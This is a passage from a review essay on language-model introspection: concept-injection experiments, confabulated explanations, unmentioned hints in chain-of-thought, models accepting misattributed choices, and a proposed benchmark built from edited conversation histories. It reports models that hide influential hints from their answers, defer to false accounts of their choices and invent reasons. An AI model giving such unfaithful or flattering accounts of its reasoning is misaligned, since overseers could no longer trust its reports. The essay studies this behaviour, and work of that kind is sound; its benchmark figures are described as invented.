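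Lederman and Mahowald used questions more like the real test. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself. They excluded those layers, but some bias remained at the others. At layer 30 and the highest injection strength, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent answers. It also agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3% of them.

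At these layers, the rates stayed below the rate for the main question, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect. But some of Qwen's detections probably reflect a tendency to agree that something strange is happening.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, published in September, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) largely avoided this problem. They showed a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the affected word or "none". A bias towards yes may lead the model to name a label, but it can't help the model find the right one. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not draw on anything it had already written.

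On average, Gemma 3 12B found the right position in 66% of injected trials, Qwen3-4B in 54% and Llama 3.1 8B in 44%, while guessing among the positions would give 10%. These are strong results for such small models, but they cover only concepts that had worked well in earlier trials. Llama correctly answered "none" in only 63% of trials without an injection, and in 13% when the labels were digits in random order.

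### Unusual input or altered activations

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model can pass Lindsey's direct test by noticing that its state is unusual, without recognising that someone has altered its activations. They added trials in which they did not tamper with the activations and only told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injection in these trials too.

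Singh and colleagues then let the models choose a third answer, that the prompt had manipulated them. Llama still mostly answered that someone had altered its activations, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models could not reliably distinguish an unusual prompt from a change to their activations.

Lindsey had suggested that a mechanism for detecting anomalies might explain the result. Zou and colleagues accept this but argue that detecting an anomaly in its own activations is a form of introspection if the model's report depends on that anomaly. Singh and colleagues also require evidence that the model represents its own states as states. They disagree partly about what "introspection" means. The weaker sense is useful for judging explanations of choices, because it would link the report to what happened inside the model. But the three-answer test shows that a model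 can detect a disturbance while being wrong about its cause.

### Signals that the answer leaves out

A model may also deny something it has information about. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it read the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking about it, so the model could detect it only from the activations stored for that exchange. They also fixed the model's first reply in advance, so the wording of that reply could not reveal the injection. They measured the probability that the model would answer "yes".

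With a plain description of the experiment, this probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how information could travel from a model's earlier activations to its later ones. With both added, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

If the document had only made the model more willing to say yes, both the detection rate and the false alarm rate should have risen. The model's ability to tell the two cases apart, measured by d′, increased from about 0.1 to about 2.2. At the original d′, a false alarm rate of 0.8% would correspond to a detection rate of about 1%. The document therefore seems to have done more than lower the model's threshold for saying yes.

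Understanding the mechanism may not have been what helped, though. A prompt that wrongly said the researchers had retrained the model worked about as well. The best result, a balanced accuracy of 84%, came from asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", with meaningless filler text in place of the document. Larger models responded to the document in opposite ways:

| Model | Balanced accuracy without the document | With the document |
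|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Some bias remained here too. Injections hardly changed the answers to simple factual questions, but they shifted answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, they shifted these answers more than the answer to the question about the injection.

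Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for signals missing from the model's answer by applying its final output step to earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. This estimates what the model would say if processing stopped at a given layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern on trials where their models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, whereas injections lowered those odds for ordinary questions whose answer was no.

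Such a signal doesn't establish that anything like noticing took place, and neither do pupils that widen after a swap nobody reports. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. With the best prompt, its late layers pointed to "programming" in 99.9% of cases and "death" in 89%, but never to "cats" or "bread". So traces of some concepts persisted. The researchers accept that a persisting trace is not the same as recognition, and the concepts were easiest to read out under a prompt where detection was at chance.

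One possible cause of the late drop is training that discourages models from claiming inner states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers some support for this. According to a summary by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, removing activity associated with refusals from Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Balanced accuracy therefore rose from 55% to 78%, so the model did not merely become less cautious.

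*Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026) found that the same kind of intervention can have very different effects depending on the prompt. The experiments used models that read both images and text, and added a second pattern meant to encourage reports of injections. With one prompt, reports rose from zero to 80% of injected trials, and the model correctly reported the concept as a thought in 38.7%. With another, the added pattern mainly produced false alarms, which occurred on 83% of trials without an injection. "Apple" was again among the thoughts the model reported. With a version of Lindsey's introduction, the model reported seeing the injected concept in the image in 49% of trials.

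Researchers who find a hidden signal therefore need to check that drawing it out makes the model's answers more accurate, not just more often positive. Zou and colleagues could check this more precisely because they identified some of the components involved. One small group influenced whether the model reported an injection, and another helped select the position. When they reset the first group to its normal state, the model mostly stopped naming positions, even when the second group still carried the position.

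### From "did I mean it?" to "why did I choose it?"

The late 2026 studies repeat and extend the direct test on open models. No one outside Anthropic appears to have replicated the "bread" test on Claude, since adding activity to the model requires access that only Anthropic has. The evidence on whether a model meant a reply therefore comes mainly from older Claude models and from the related experiment on Llama.

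That evidence still counts against the idea that a model asked about its own reply can only reread the words, because activations from before the reply can affect whether the model accepts it. If a model chose response B because of its price, a later explanation could draw on activations that the price influenced.

But Lindsey's own transcripts show why one can't assume this. Opus 4.1's answer about intention depended on the injected pattern. After accepting the injected word, though, the model also explained why it had come to mind, and Lindsey describes these explanations as confabulated. It gave one of them confidently, but in the "bread" example it found its own story bizarre and retreated from it.

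The two questions also require different information. To judge whether it meant to say "bread", a model only needs to compare one word with what its earlier activations predicted. Explaining a choice requires information about which features of the options led to it, and a stored leaning towards B doesn't by itself include that information.

A model that is equally likely to answer "tea" or "coffee" has no preference to draw on. If an experimenter replaced its "tea" with "coffee" and injected "coffee" into its internal state, the model might accept the new answer, but only because the injection had created a preference.

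## Checking explanations against reasons known in advance

Both people and models can give sensible reasons for choices they did not make. Participants in the face experiment praised women they had not chosen, and Claude Opus 4.5 found fault with a preference for manicured lawns that it had never expressed. These cases show that a plausible reason need not come from what caused the choice, but not that people or models also make up reasons for choices they did make.

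### From swapped choices to ordinary ones

In 2005, Johansson and colleagues raised the radical possibility that confabulation is normal even when no choice has been swapped. The argument depends on how similar people's explanations of swapped and ordinary choices are, but two different processes can produce the same words.

Suppose that the eyes cause 50% of choices between faces, the hair 30% and the smile 20%. On control trials, participants remember the cause and report it correctly. On swap trials, they see the face they rejected and make up a reason, mentioning eyes, hair and smiles in the same proportions by coincidence. Raters would find no difference between the two sets of reports. Yet every control report would be correct, while the swap reports would name the cause of the original choice only by chance, in 38% of cases (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Only the control reports are grounded,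 because on a control trial, a participant who had chosen a face for its hair would have said so.

The two sets of reports would look the same if everyone guessed on every trial, so comparing their wording can't show whether ordinary explanations are grounded.

The similarity is still some evidence for the radical reading, because clear differences would have counted against it. Suppose someone gives that reading a 20% chance, and thinks the reports are certain to look alike if it is true and 50% likely to look alike if it is false. Finding that they look alike should raise their estimate from 20% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%.

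In 2006, Johansson and colleagues also considered the opposite possibility, that participants were describing their original reasons on both kinds of trial. They found this unconvincing because many reports matched the swapped-in face so well. That is evidence against all the reports describing the original reasons, but a vague remark about nice eyes could still have done so.

A better test compares explanations with what people's choices actually depended on. Morris, Carlson and colleagues did this for choices between homes to rent and between films in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size or kitchen quality, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices, allowing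 for shortcuts such as basing a choice on a single attribute.

The average participant's reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 in a study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 on average for the homes. About half of the participants in the two home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without these participants the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82.

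People might achieve this by common sense, or by working out their preferences from their own choices. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each person's choices to an observer, who estimated the weights and was paid more for greater accuracy. The observers' average correlation was lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Moore and Haggard suggest in *Commentary on ‘How Something Can Be Said About Telling More’* that people explain their actions in the same way that they explain why a tree fell down. If so, a well-informed observer should do about as well as the chooser, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

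These results count against the idea that confabulation is the norm for all ordinary choices. But they may not apply to choices between faces, because the participants chose between options with clearly defined attributes and knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they decided. Some participants also did worse than chance.

### A secret choice that nobody had made

With a language model, an experimenter can ensure that the model made no earlier choice to explain. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, did this with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The user showed the model ten numbered options and asked it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The testing software, rather than the model, wrote this reply.

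Every run of the game had the same transcript up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so the model could not have settled on option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. When the user later asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten options. Its answer also changed when the question was repeated at different points in the game.

In another condition, the system prompt stated that the model's secret choice was option 8. The models assigned about 99.9% of their answer probability to that option. Each option had a two-digit value, and when asked for the value of their choice, both models gave the correct value in all 160 cases. Shkolnikov also let the models pick an option at random and left the pick in the transcript. Their later answers matched the pick in about 99% of cases.

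Shkolnikov then asked the model why it had chosen its option. After a random pick, the model defended whichever option it had picked. This explanation can't show why the model picked 7 instead of 3, because the model's state was the same in both cases and only the random draw differed. It could still correctly explain why 7 was likely. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report as evidence that the choice or reason already existed.

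Shkolnikov gave the models a reason along with the choice. The system prompt stated that the model had chosen option 8 "because it is an even-numbered option", and the models repeated this when asked. But any reader could have found that reason in the transcript. It also hadn't caused a choice, since the experimenter had selected option 8, and it applied to four of the other options too.

This shows that models can repeat a reason they have been given, but not that they can identify one that isn't written down. The paper doesn't report how often they repeated the reason, or how often they said that a random pick was arbitrary, which would have been the best answer.

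### Hints that models use but do not mention

A planted reason can test whether an explanation is grounded only if it influences the choice. Many researchers try to plant such a reason by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one test of this kind. A model first answers the question without a hint. The researcher then asks again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is some other option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researcher can check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

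The best-known study of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025). It tested reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, often failed to mention the hints that had influenced their answers. They acknowledged some types of hint in as few as 25% of cases.

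Later results suggest that a model may not mention a hint even when it has information about the hint's influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes a keyword search that found acknowledgments of a hint in 87.5% of models' thinking texts but only 28.6% of their answers. A model that discusses a hint in its thinking but not in its answer resembles a participant who notices a swap but doesn't report it.

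Mentioning the hint doesn't prove that an explanation is grounded either. The hint is in the prompt, so a model might mention it even if the hint didn't change its answer.

Some switches would also have happened without the hint. Suppose a model moves to the professor's option 30% of the time with the hint, and 3% of the time when asked again without it. About one in ten of the switches would have happened anyway, so an explanation that leaves out the hint could be correct in those cases. Nisbett and Wilson had the same problem with the word pairs that made students name a detergent, because they could not tell which students the words had influenced.

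Repeated sampling at least measures how much a hint matters overall, and it also works for causes that nobody planted. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of numbers a piece of code would return. It made this error in 26 of 30 responses when the code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", so the misleading names caused most of the errors.

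Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would have changed their behaviour. The models improved, even on kinds of prompts that were not in their training, including questions with planted hints. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words had weaker and more mixed results. Training on hints alone may also generalise poorly. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with hints but by only 2 points on more general ones.

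Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for interpreting a model's activations, but it predicted the effects of prompt changes no better with them than with the transcript alone. One tool produces plain-language descriptions of activations. These usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the prompt changes that had an effect.

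### Reasons put in place by training

A hint is visible to anyone who reads the prompt. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instead planted reasons through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). They trained the 2024 models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as between flats for Macbeth and between refrigerators for Thor.

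Each character's options differed on five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character always chose the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here each x is the option's value on one attribute, on a common scale, and each w is the weight the character gives that attribute. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and quiet a weight of 20. If one flat is 0.5 better for ceiling height and the other is 0.6 better for quiet, the first gains 40 points for its ceilings and the second gains 12 for quiet. If nothing else differs, he chooses the first flat. The training data contained 50 such choices for each character but never stated the weights.

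The researchers then had the models make new choices and estimated from these the weights they were actually using, which closely matched the planted ones (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87). In separate conversations, they asked the models to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without making a choice. The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and those that guided the fine-tuned models' choices:

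| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the characters' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The figures in the last row are for characters whose weights were not used in the further training. That training also helped the models describe preferences that nobody had planted. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

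The models could not have worked out the planted weights from common sense, because the weights were random and the original models could not guess them. They also could not have looked back at their choices, which were in other conversations. Their reports would presumably have been different if the weights had been different, and a grounded explanation needs this kind of dependence.

But the reports may not depend on the process that makes the choices. Training may have taught the models how to choose for Macbeth and, separately, how to describe his tastes. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and do not claim that the models introspect. Researchers could investigate it by altering a model's activations to change the weights it uses when choosing, then checking whether its reports change to match. The reports also describe general preferences, and the researchers did not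 ask the models to explain any particular choice.

Another limitation of the comparison is that the original models had never seen the characters' choices. An outside model that had seen them might have worked out the weights just as well.

### Why an outsider should answer the same question

A correct explanation may come from information only the model has, or from a good guess based on what anyone can see. To tell these apart, researchers can give an outsider the same evidence and ask it the same question. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, uses the term **privileged access hypothesis** for the idea that a model can draw on internal information that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour.

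Experimenters set a model's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its next token, so they can check the model's report of it. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites work by Song and colleagues which found that another model, given the same prompt and text, could infer the temperature just as accurately. A model may therefore report its temperature correctly just by noticing how unusual the text is.

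In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, using a second model for comparison. They trained the first model to predict a property of the answer it would give, such as the answer's second letter, without writing the answer first. They could check each prediction by running the model, so they did not need to plant a reason. They then trained the second model on the same kind of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested how well both predicted that behaviour on new tasks.

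Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly in 48.5% of cases, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly in 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly in 49.4% of cases, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly in 36.6%. More training examples did not close the gap. After the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, its predictions matched its new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and its old behaviour in 21.7%.

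A model could do this by working out its answer internally and reading off the second letter. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access but point out that the model would not need to represent its own internal states. It also would not need to know why it would give that answer.

Song and colleagues explain the advantage differently. As Lindsey summarises their argument, models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. Once Song and colleagues accounted for similarity, they found no further advantage. The best outside predictor is therefore a model that closely resembles the tested one, not just a more capable one.

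In the test by Binder and colleagues that comes closest to asking for a reason, Llama had no advantage in predicting its own behavior. They trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would affect Llama's answers. Llama was right in 74.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 76.5%.

If an outsider does equally well, the model's explanation may still be grounded, because the real cause may also be easy to guess. A woman who chose a flat because it was cheap is right to say so, even if her neighbours would have said the same. A planted reason is therefore most useful when an outsider is unlikely to guess it, as with Macbeth's random weights.

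The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes examining whether a model uses the same internal computation to make a decision and to report on it. Such a test would address the main doubt about the trained preferences, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers generally lack for the leading commercial models.

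## Which features of the human experiments carry over to language models

Researchers can copy the card trick without access to a model's internals, by changing what the model appears to have chosen and asking it to explain the choice. What they can learn from this depends on which parts of the human method still work when the participant is a program that rereads a transcript.

| Feature | In people | In language models | Carries over? |
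|---|---|---|---|
| Control trials | The same trial with nothing swapped | The same conversation with nothing changed | Yes |
| Sorting reasons by the option they fit | Original option, swapped option or either | Original option, swapped option or either | Yes |
| Weak preferences | People object less often | Models give way more easily | Yes |
| Trust in the experimenter | People expect a laboratory to be reliable | Training encourages models to accept the user's account | With changes |
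| Cost of objecting | Embarrassment, or seeming difficult | A trained reluctance to contradict the user | With changes |
| Covert detection | Wider pupils, later memory tests | Activations and token probabilities | With changes |
| Fading memory | The choice may be forgotten or never compared with the outcome | The transcript does not fade | No |
| Growing suspicion | One odd outcome can make people wary of the next | Each trial can start with a new transcript | No |

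### Controls, reasons and weak preferences

Control trials need little adaptation, but researchers can't always produce them. In one test by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 read transcripts in which its supposed earlier turns showed serious misbehaviour, and it disowned 88% of them. The researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had behaved that badly, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown its own misbehaviour. A model that disowned all bad behaviour would have scored at least as well.

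Researchers can also sort a model's reasons by the option they fit. In the largest misattribution study, Wu sorted the human annotators' reasons this way but classified the models' replies only by whether they detected the false statement, accepted it or were ambiguous. We therefore don't know how often a model agreed that it had preferred A and then gave reasons that fit B, as some of the pension savers did. If the model's original reasons are still in the transcript, repeating them would show only that it had reread them.

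*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) instead sorts explanations by the cause they give. The researchers inserted a thought into a model's reasoning, such as a health concern about Coca-Cola, then asked the model why it had left out something it would normally mention. An explanation counted as disclosure if it named the inserted thought as the cause, as fabricated if it gave a specific but false cause, and as evasive if it gave no cause. As with planted hints, the experimenter knows what produced the answer, but a model may disclose the inserted thought only because it can still read it.

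Weak preferences make both people and models easier to sway. Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's first answer and gave it opposing advice. Gemma kept its answer at least half the time only if its confidence was at least 77% when the adviser was 50% accurate, 92% at 60% accuracy and 96% at 70%. Because the advice openly disagreed with Gemma's answer, this result doesn't show that models detect more swaps when they are confident, but it is a good reason to measure preference strength before any swap test.

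### Trust, the cost of objecting and covert detection

Marchant and colleagues suggest that when an outcome looks wrong, participants must decide whether they or the experimenter made a mistake. Models tend to accept what they are told, as trusting participants do, but this habit comes from training and may apply to any user. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings makes models too deferential, and propose testing models without this training.

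A model also has good reason to accept an odd answer as its own, because random sampling can select a less probable answer. Shkolnikov gave two models factual records and asked yes-or-no questions about them. When the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false, including some where the model gave the true answer a higher probability. A model with an uncharacteristic answer in its own turn is in a similar position to the participants who thought they had pressed the wrong key.

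People and models may also have different reasons for not objecting. A person may stay silent to avoid embarrassment. If training rewarded a model for agreeing with users, that could affect its answers in much the same way, whether or not the model feels embarrassed. An experimenter can reduce this effect by telling the model that corrections are welcome, but the instruction may also make it expect mistakes.

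To test for covert detection, researchers can look for signals in a model's activations, much as they looked for wider pupils in people. Lindsey showed that activations can represent something that doesn't appear in the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.1 was asked to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, its middle layers strongly represented the word, but the signal had faded to its normal level by the final layer. In older Claude models, the signal was still above normal in the final layer. A sign of a mismatch could similarly be present in a model's activations without appearing in its answer.

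### Memory and suspicion

Models do not forget a written choice as people might. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and other models scored close to the maximum on memory tasks designed for people. To make the memory limits more human, the researchers built an agent that saved short notes and then had to answer from those notes alone. Experimenters could use the same method in a swap test, but they would then be deciding how much the model forgets.

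Long conversations produce errors that look like forgetting. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to think of an object and answer up to 250 yes-or-no questions about it. It contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average. It still contradicted itself in 158 of 200 games when the researchers stated the object at every step, so a missing memory can't be the whole explanation.

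A choice that nobody has written down is a different matter. In another game, Huang and colleagues asked 17 models from 2024 and 2025 to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. They then asked whether the number was 1, in separate runs whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 runs for each number. A player who had really settled on a number would say yes to only that number, so across many games

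P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the models, the sum was 0.05 or less, because they denied almost every number. It was near 1 for a few models, but at least one of these results looks like a coincidence. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the sum was 1.09 with ten numbers, 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty. A sum of 1 wouldn't prove that a model had picked a number anyway, since a model that always said yes to 7 and no to the others would also reach it. (A reasoning model could write its number in its hidden reasoning, but if the developer keeps that reasoning, it is part of the transcript.)

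Forgetting doesn't fully explain the human results either. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people rated how sympathetic 20 faces looked, and the researchers later altered three of each person's ratings by three points. Participants missed many of the changes. But when they tried to recall their original ratings after learning of the changes, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials. They also remembered the original ratings no better after catching a change than after missing one. So people too can have the evidence they need to catch a change and not use it.

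Suspicion can grow over a series of trials only if the subject has some record or memory of the earlier ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, a model could not see what it had written in earlier sessions, so the researchers avoided concluding that it had failed to learn from its mistakes. An experimenter could let suspicion build up by putting 15 trials in one conversation, but the model could then look back at every earlier swap, whereas a human participant has to rely on memory.

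### What evidence of the original choice remains

When a user misattributes a choice to a model, the model can still read its original reply alongside the user's false account, so if it accepts that account, it has not forgotten its choice. The human equivalent would be a participant who still holds the photograph they chose while the experimenter insists that they chose the other one.

When a model's answer is replaced and the model reads the edited conversation afresh, no record of the original answer remains. Whether the model works out its answer again or uses activations from before the reply, the result shows only what it would probably have said. A model with no preference between two answers therefore has nothing to indicate which one it gave, whereas a person who likes two faces equally may still remember pointing at the one on the left.

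Suppose that a model picks B with probability p, that a replacement always reverses its choice, and that the reply is a bare label, so its style gives nothing away. If the transcript now shows A, the evidence that someone replaced the reply is

P(A shown | replaced) / P(A shown | untouched) = p / (1 − p)

This ratio is 1 for an evenly balanced choice, so the label is no evidence of a swap. If the model picks B 80% of the time, the ratio is 4, and if it picks B 99% of the time, the ratio is 99. Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability to any of its replies being false and weights a missed swap the same as a false alarm. Under the threshold rule for reporting swaps, it should object only at a ratio of 99 or more. Even a model with perfectly accurate estimates of its own choice probabilities should therefore accept the reversal of an 80% preference, so its failure to object would not be evidence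 of poor self-knowledge.

This matters for the preference test by Wang and colleagues, which kept only questions that a model had answered the same way in all seven versions. That filter alone does not guarantee that a model had strong evidence against the inserted answer. A model that favours an option just 65% of the time will still pick it seven times in a row about once in 20 attempts, and the ratio is then only 1.9. Most of the questions they kept were probably more one-sided than this. They also told the models that someone might have tampered with the replies, which should have lowered the threshold.

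If the inserted reply is longer than a label, the model can also object to its style, as the Claude models often did in that test.

### The closest match to the card trick

Replacing a model's earlier reply in the transcript comes closest to the human experiment when the reply is a single word, both options are plausible and the model reliably prefers the option that was replaced. When the model rereads the question, it leans towards its usual answer again, which conflicts with the answer shown. The user doesn't have to say anything false about the transcript. Because the transcript doesn't record the model's leaning, the model has to draw on its own preference to object, much as a participant has to draw on something other than the card.

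Lindsey's "bread" experiment has most of these features, and it provides evidence that a model's judgment about whether it meant to say a word can depend on its state before the reply. But "bread" was an absurd thing to say about a crooked painting, whereas a swapped face is a plausible choice. Lindsey also hinted at a mistake by asking whether the model had meant to say the word, while participants in the card experiment only had to explain why they had chosen the face.

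Even in its best form, this test measures the model's usual preferences, not its memory of a choice. Some human tests don't fully separate the two either. In the third experiment by Marchant and colleagues, participants could object by pressing a button that read "I actually prefer the other face". A participant who had forgotten which face they clicked could press it correctly if they remembered the other face and still preferred it.

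Misattribution is more like the case where an official wrote down the wrong line-up number and read it back to the witness, except that the model also has an exact record of its answer. It is a better test of whether a model will correct a user than of what the model knows about its own choice.

### Running the same choice again

A person can make a particular choice for the first time only once, so the researchers in the 2005 face experiment had to compare some participants' explanations of swapped choices with other participants' explanations of unswapped choices between the same faces. With a model, researchers can start from the same transcript and run it with and without the swap. Kumaran and colleagues put each of 2,000 questions to Gemma in 36 versions, for 72,000 trials.

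Repeating a question also shows how strong a model's preference is. If a model gives the same answer about 300 times in a row, researchers can be reasonably certain that it picks that option at least 99% of the time. Where researchers can see the probabilities behind an answer, they can measure the model's confidence without asking about it or adding anything to the transcript. Asking people how confident they are may strengthen their memory of the choice.

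A model can consult a copy of itself that hasn't seen the edited reply. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have trouble working out what they would have decided without biasing information. The researchers solved this by letting a model send the question, without that information, to another instance of itself. If the same difficulty affects replaced turns, a model whose reply was changed from "tea" to "coffee" may misjudge how likely it was to say "tea", but a fresh copy could answer the question without seeing the edit.

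Thousands of runs can measure one model's behaviour very precisely for a particular wording, but they are not equivalent to thousands of participants, because a different model, or the same model asked a slightly different question, may behave differently. Repetition also adds little if the settings remove the randomness. Wu used a temperature of zero, at which a model should give nearly the same answer every time.

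### Whether to call it choice blindness

Wu calls the acceptance of a misattribution "LLM choice blindness" and describes choice blindness as failing to detect that someone has replaced one's stated choice. Misattribution fits that description poorly, because the stated choice is still in the transcript. It fits better if choice blindness means only failing to report that an outcome is not what one chose. If the experimenter instead replaces the model's turn, the model's stated choice is gone, or the model may never have made one in that conversation, so there may be no earlier choice for it to be blind to.

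The name "choice blindness" is contested even for people. Grassi and colleagues argue that participants often notice the swap without mentioning it, which would make "blindness" misleading. With models, the name could suggest a memory lapse or a failed attempt at introspection, and neither test establishes either. It would be clearer to say that a model accepted a misattribution or failed to flag a replaced turn.

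Wu's main argument doesn't depend on the name. Wu argues that a model's behaviour matters, whatever causes it, if we want to know whether we can rely on its judgements and explanations in use. To support this, Wu reversed some of the human preferences used to train reward models, which score answers so that developers can train chat models on the scores. Reversing 10% of the preferences lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a routine check could easily miss the damage. Reversing the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart changed which answer one reward model scored higher in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the clearest pairs. If people and models are most easily misled about close choices, their errors will be concentrated in the comparisons where errors do the most harm.

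If a model will defend whichever option a user says it chose, the user should not treat that defence as evidence of why it chose anything. This holds whether the model deferred to the user or never checked its answer.

Why a model accepts false statements about its choice matters for predicting what it will do in other situations. If it accepts them only out of deference, it may still describe its choice correctly when a user asks a neutral question. Wu's acceptance rates are a good reason not to tell a model what it chose, but they do not measure how often its explanations are wrong when the user describes its choice correctly.

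## Designing a benchmark from manipulated histories

A benchmark based on these experiments would measure whether a model notices a false history and, separately, whether its explanations depend on what produced its choices. The design proposed here combines parts that researchers have mostly tried one at a time. Nobody appears to have run them together, so the results in the worked examples are invented.

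### Stable choices with known causes

Each question offers two options, such as two holiday cottages that differ in price, garden, kitchen, distance from the station and cancellation terms. The researchers first apply the filter from the prefill study, keeping only questions that a model answers the same way in all seven phrasings. They should also reverse the order of the options, then ask each surviving question another 100 times. The strength of the model's preference, p, is the share of these new answers that pick its usual option. Even 100 identical answers show only that p is probably above 97%.

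Researchers should report results for weak and strong preferences separately, because a swap is much harder to recognise when the preference is weak. They will also need a large pool of questions. Wang and colleagues required at least 327 stable questions for each model, and only eight of 22 models qualified.

The questions should be about trivial matters. When Wang and colleagues used 331 questions about ethics and the behaviour of AI systems, Claude Opus 4.5 retracted opposing edits to its reasoning in 87% of cases, compared with 49% for everyday questions. Yet its balanced accuracy at detecting those edits was lower, at 53% compared with 67%. Its responses attributed the problem to the question, once describing it as a test statement about power-seeking, or treated the inserted text as the model's own mistake. Serious questions therefore add other grounds for rejecting the text and make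 a model more likely to treat the question as a test.

The next step is to give the model a reason to choose one option. Suppose cottage A offers free cancellation and cottage B does not, and the model picks A in 97% of runs. If the researchers then give both cottages free cancellation, the model picks A in only 4% of runs. The difference in cancellation terms therefore caused nearly all of the original choices of A, since the model would have made only about 4 in every 97 of them anyway.

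The benchmark also needs matching choices that the planted reason did not cause. In these, A again offers free cancellation and the model again picks A in 97% of runs, but it picks A almost as often when both cottages offer free cancellation, perhaps because A is also cheaper. Free cancellation may still have added to a preference that was already strong enough, so a model that mentions it isn't always wrong, which makes the comparison between the two groups conservative. Other questions should use a different planted feature, such as a quiet street, so that a model cannot do well by always naming the same one.

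If researchers can train the model, they can match the choices exactly. They could train one copy to value free cancellation and another to value a large garden, using only examples of choices, as in the experiment with Macbeth's flats. Both copies would then read the same listing and pick the same cottage, which has both features. An outside reader could only guess which feature mattered to each copy, because nothing in the text shows it.

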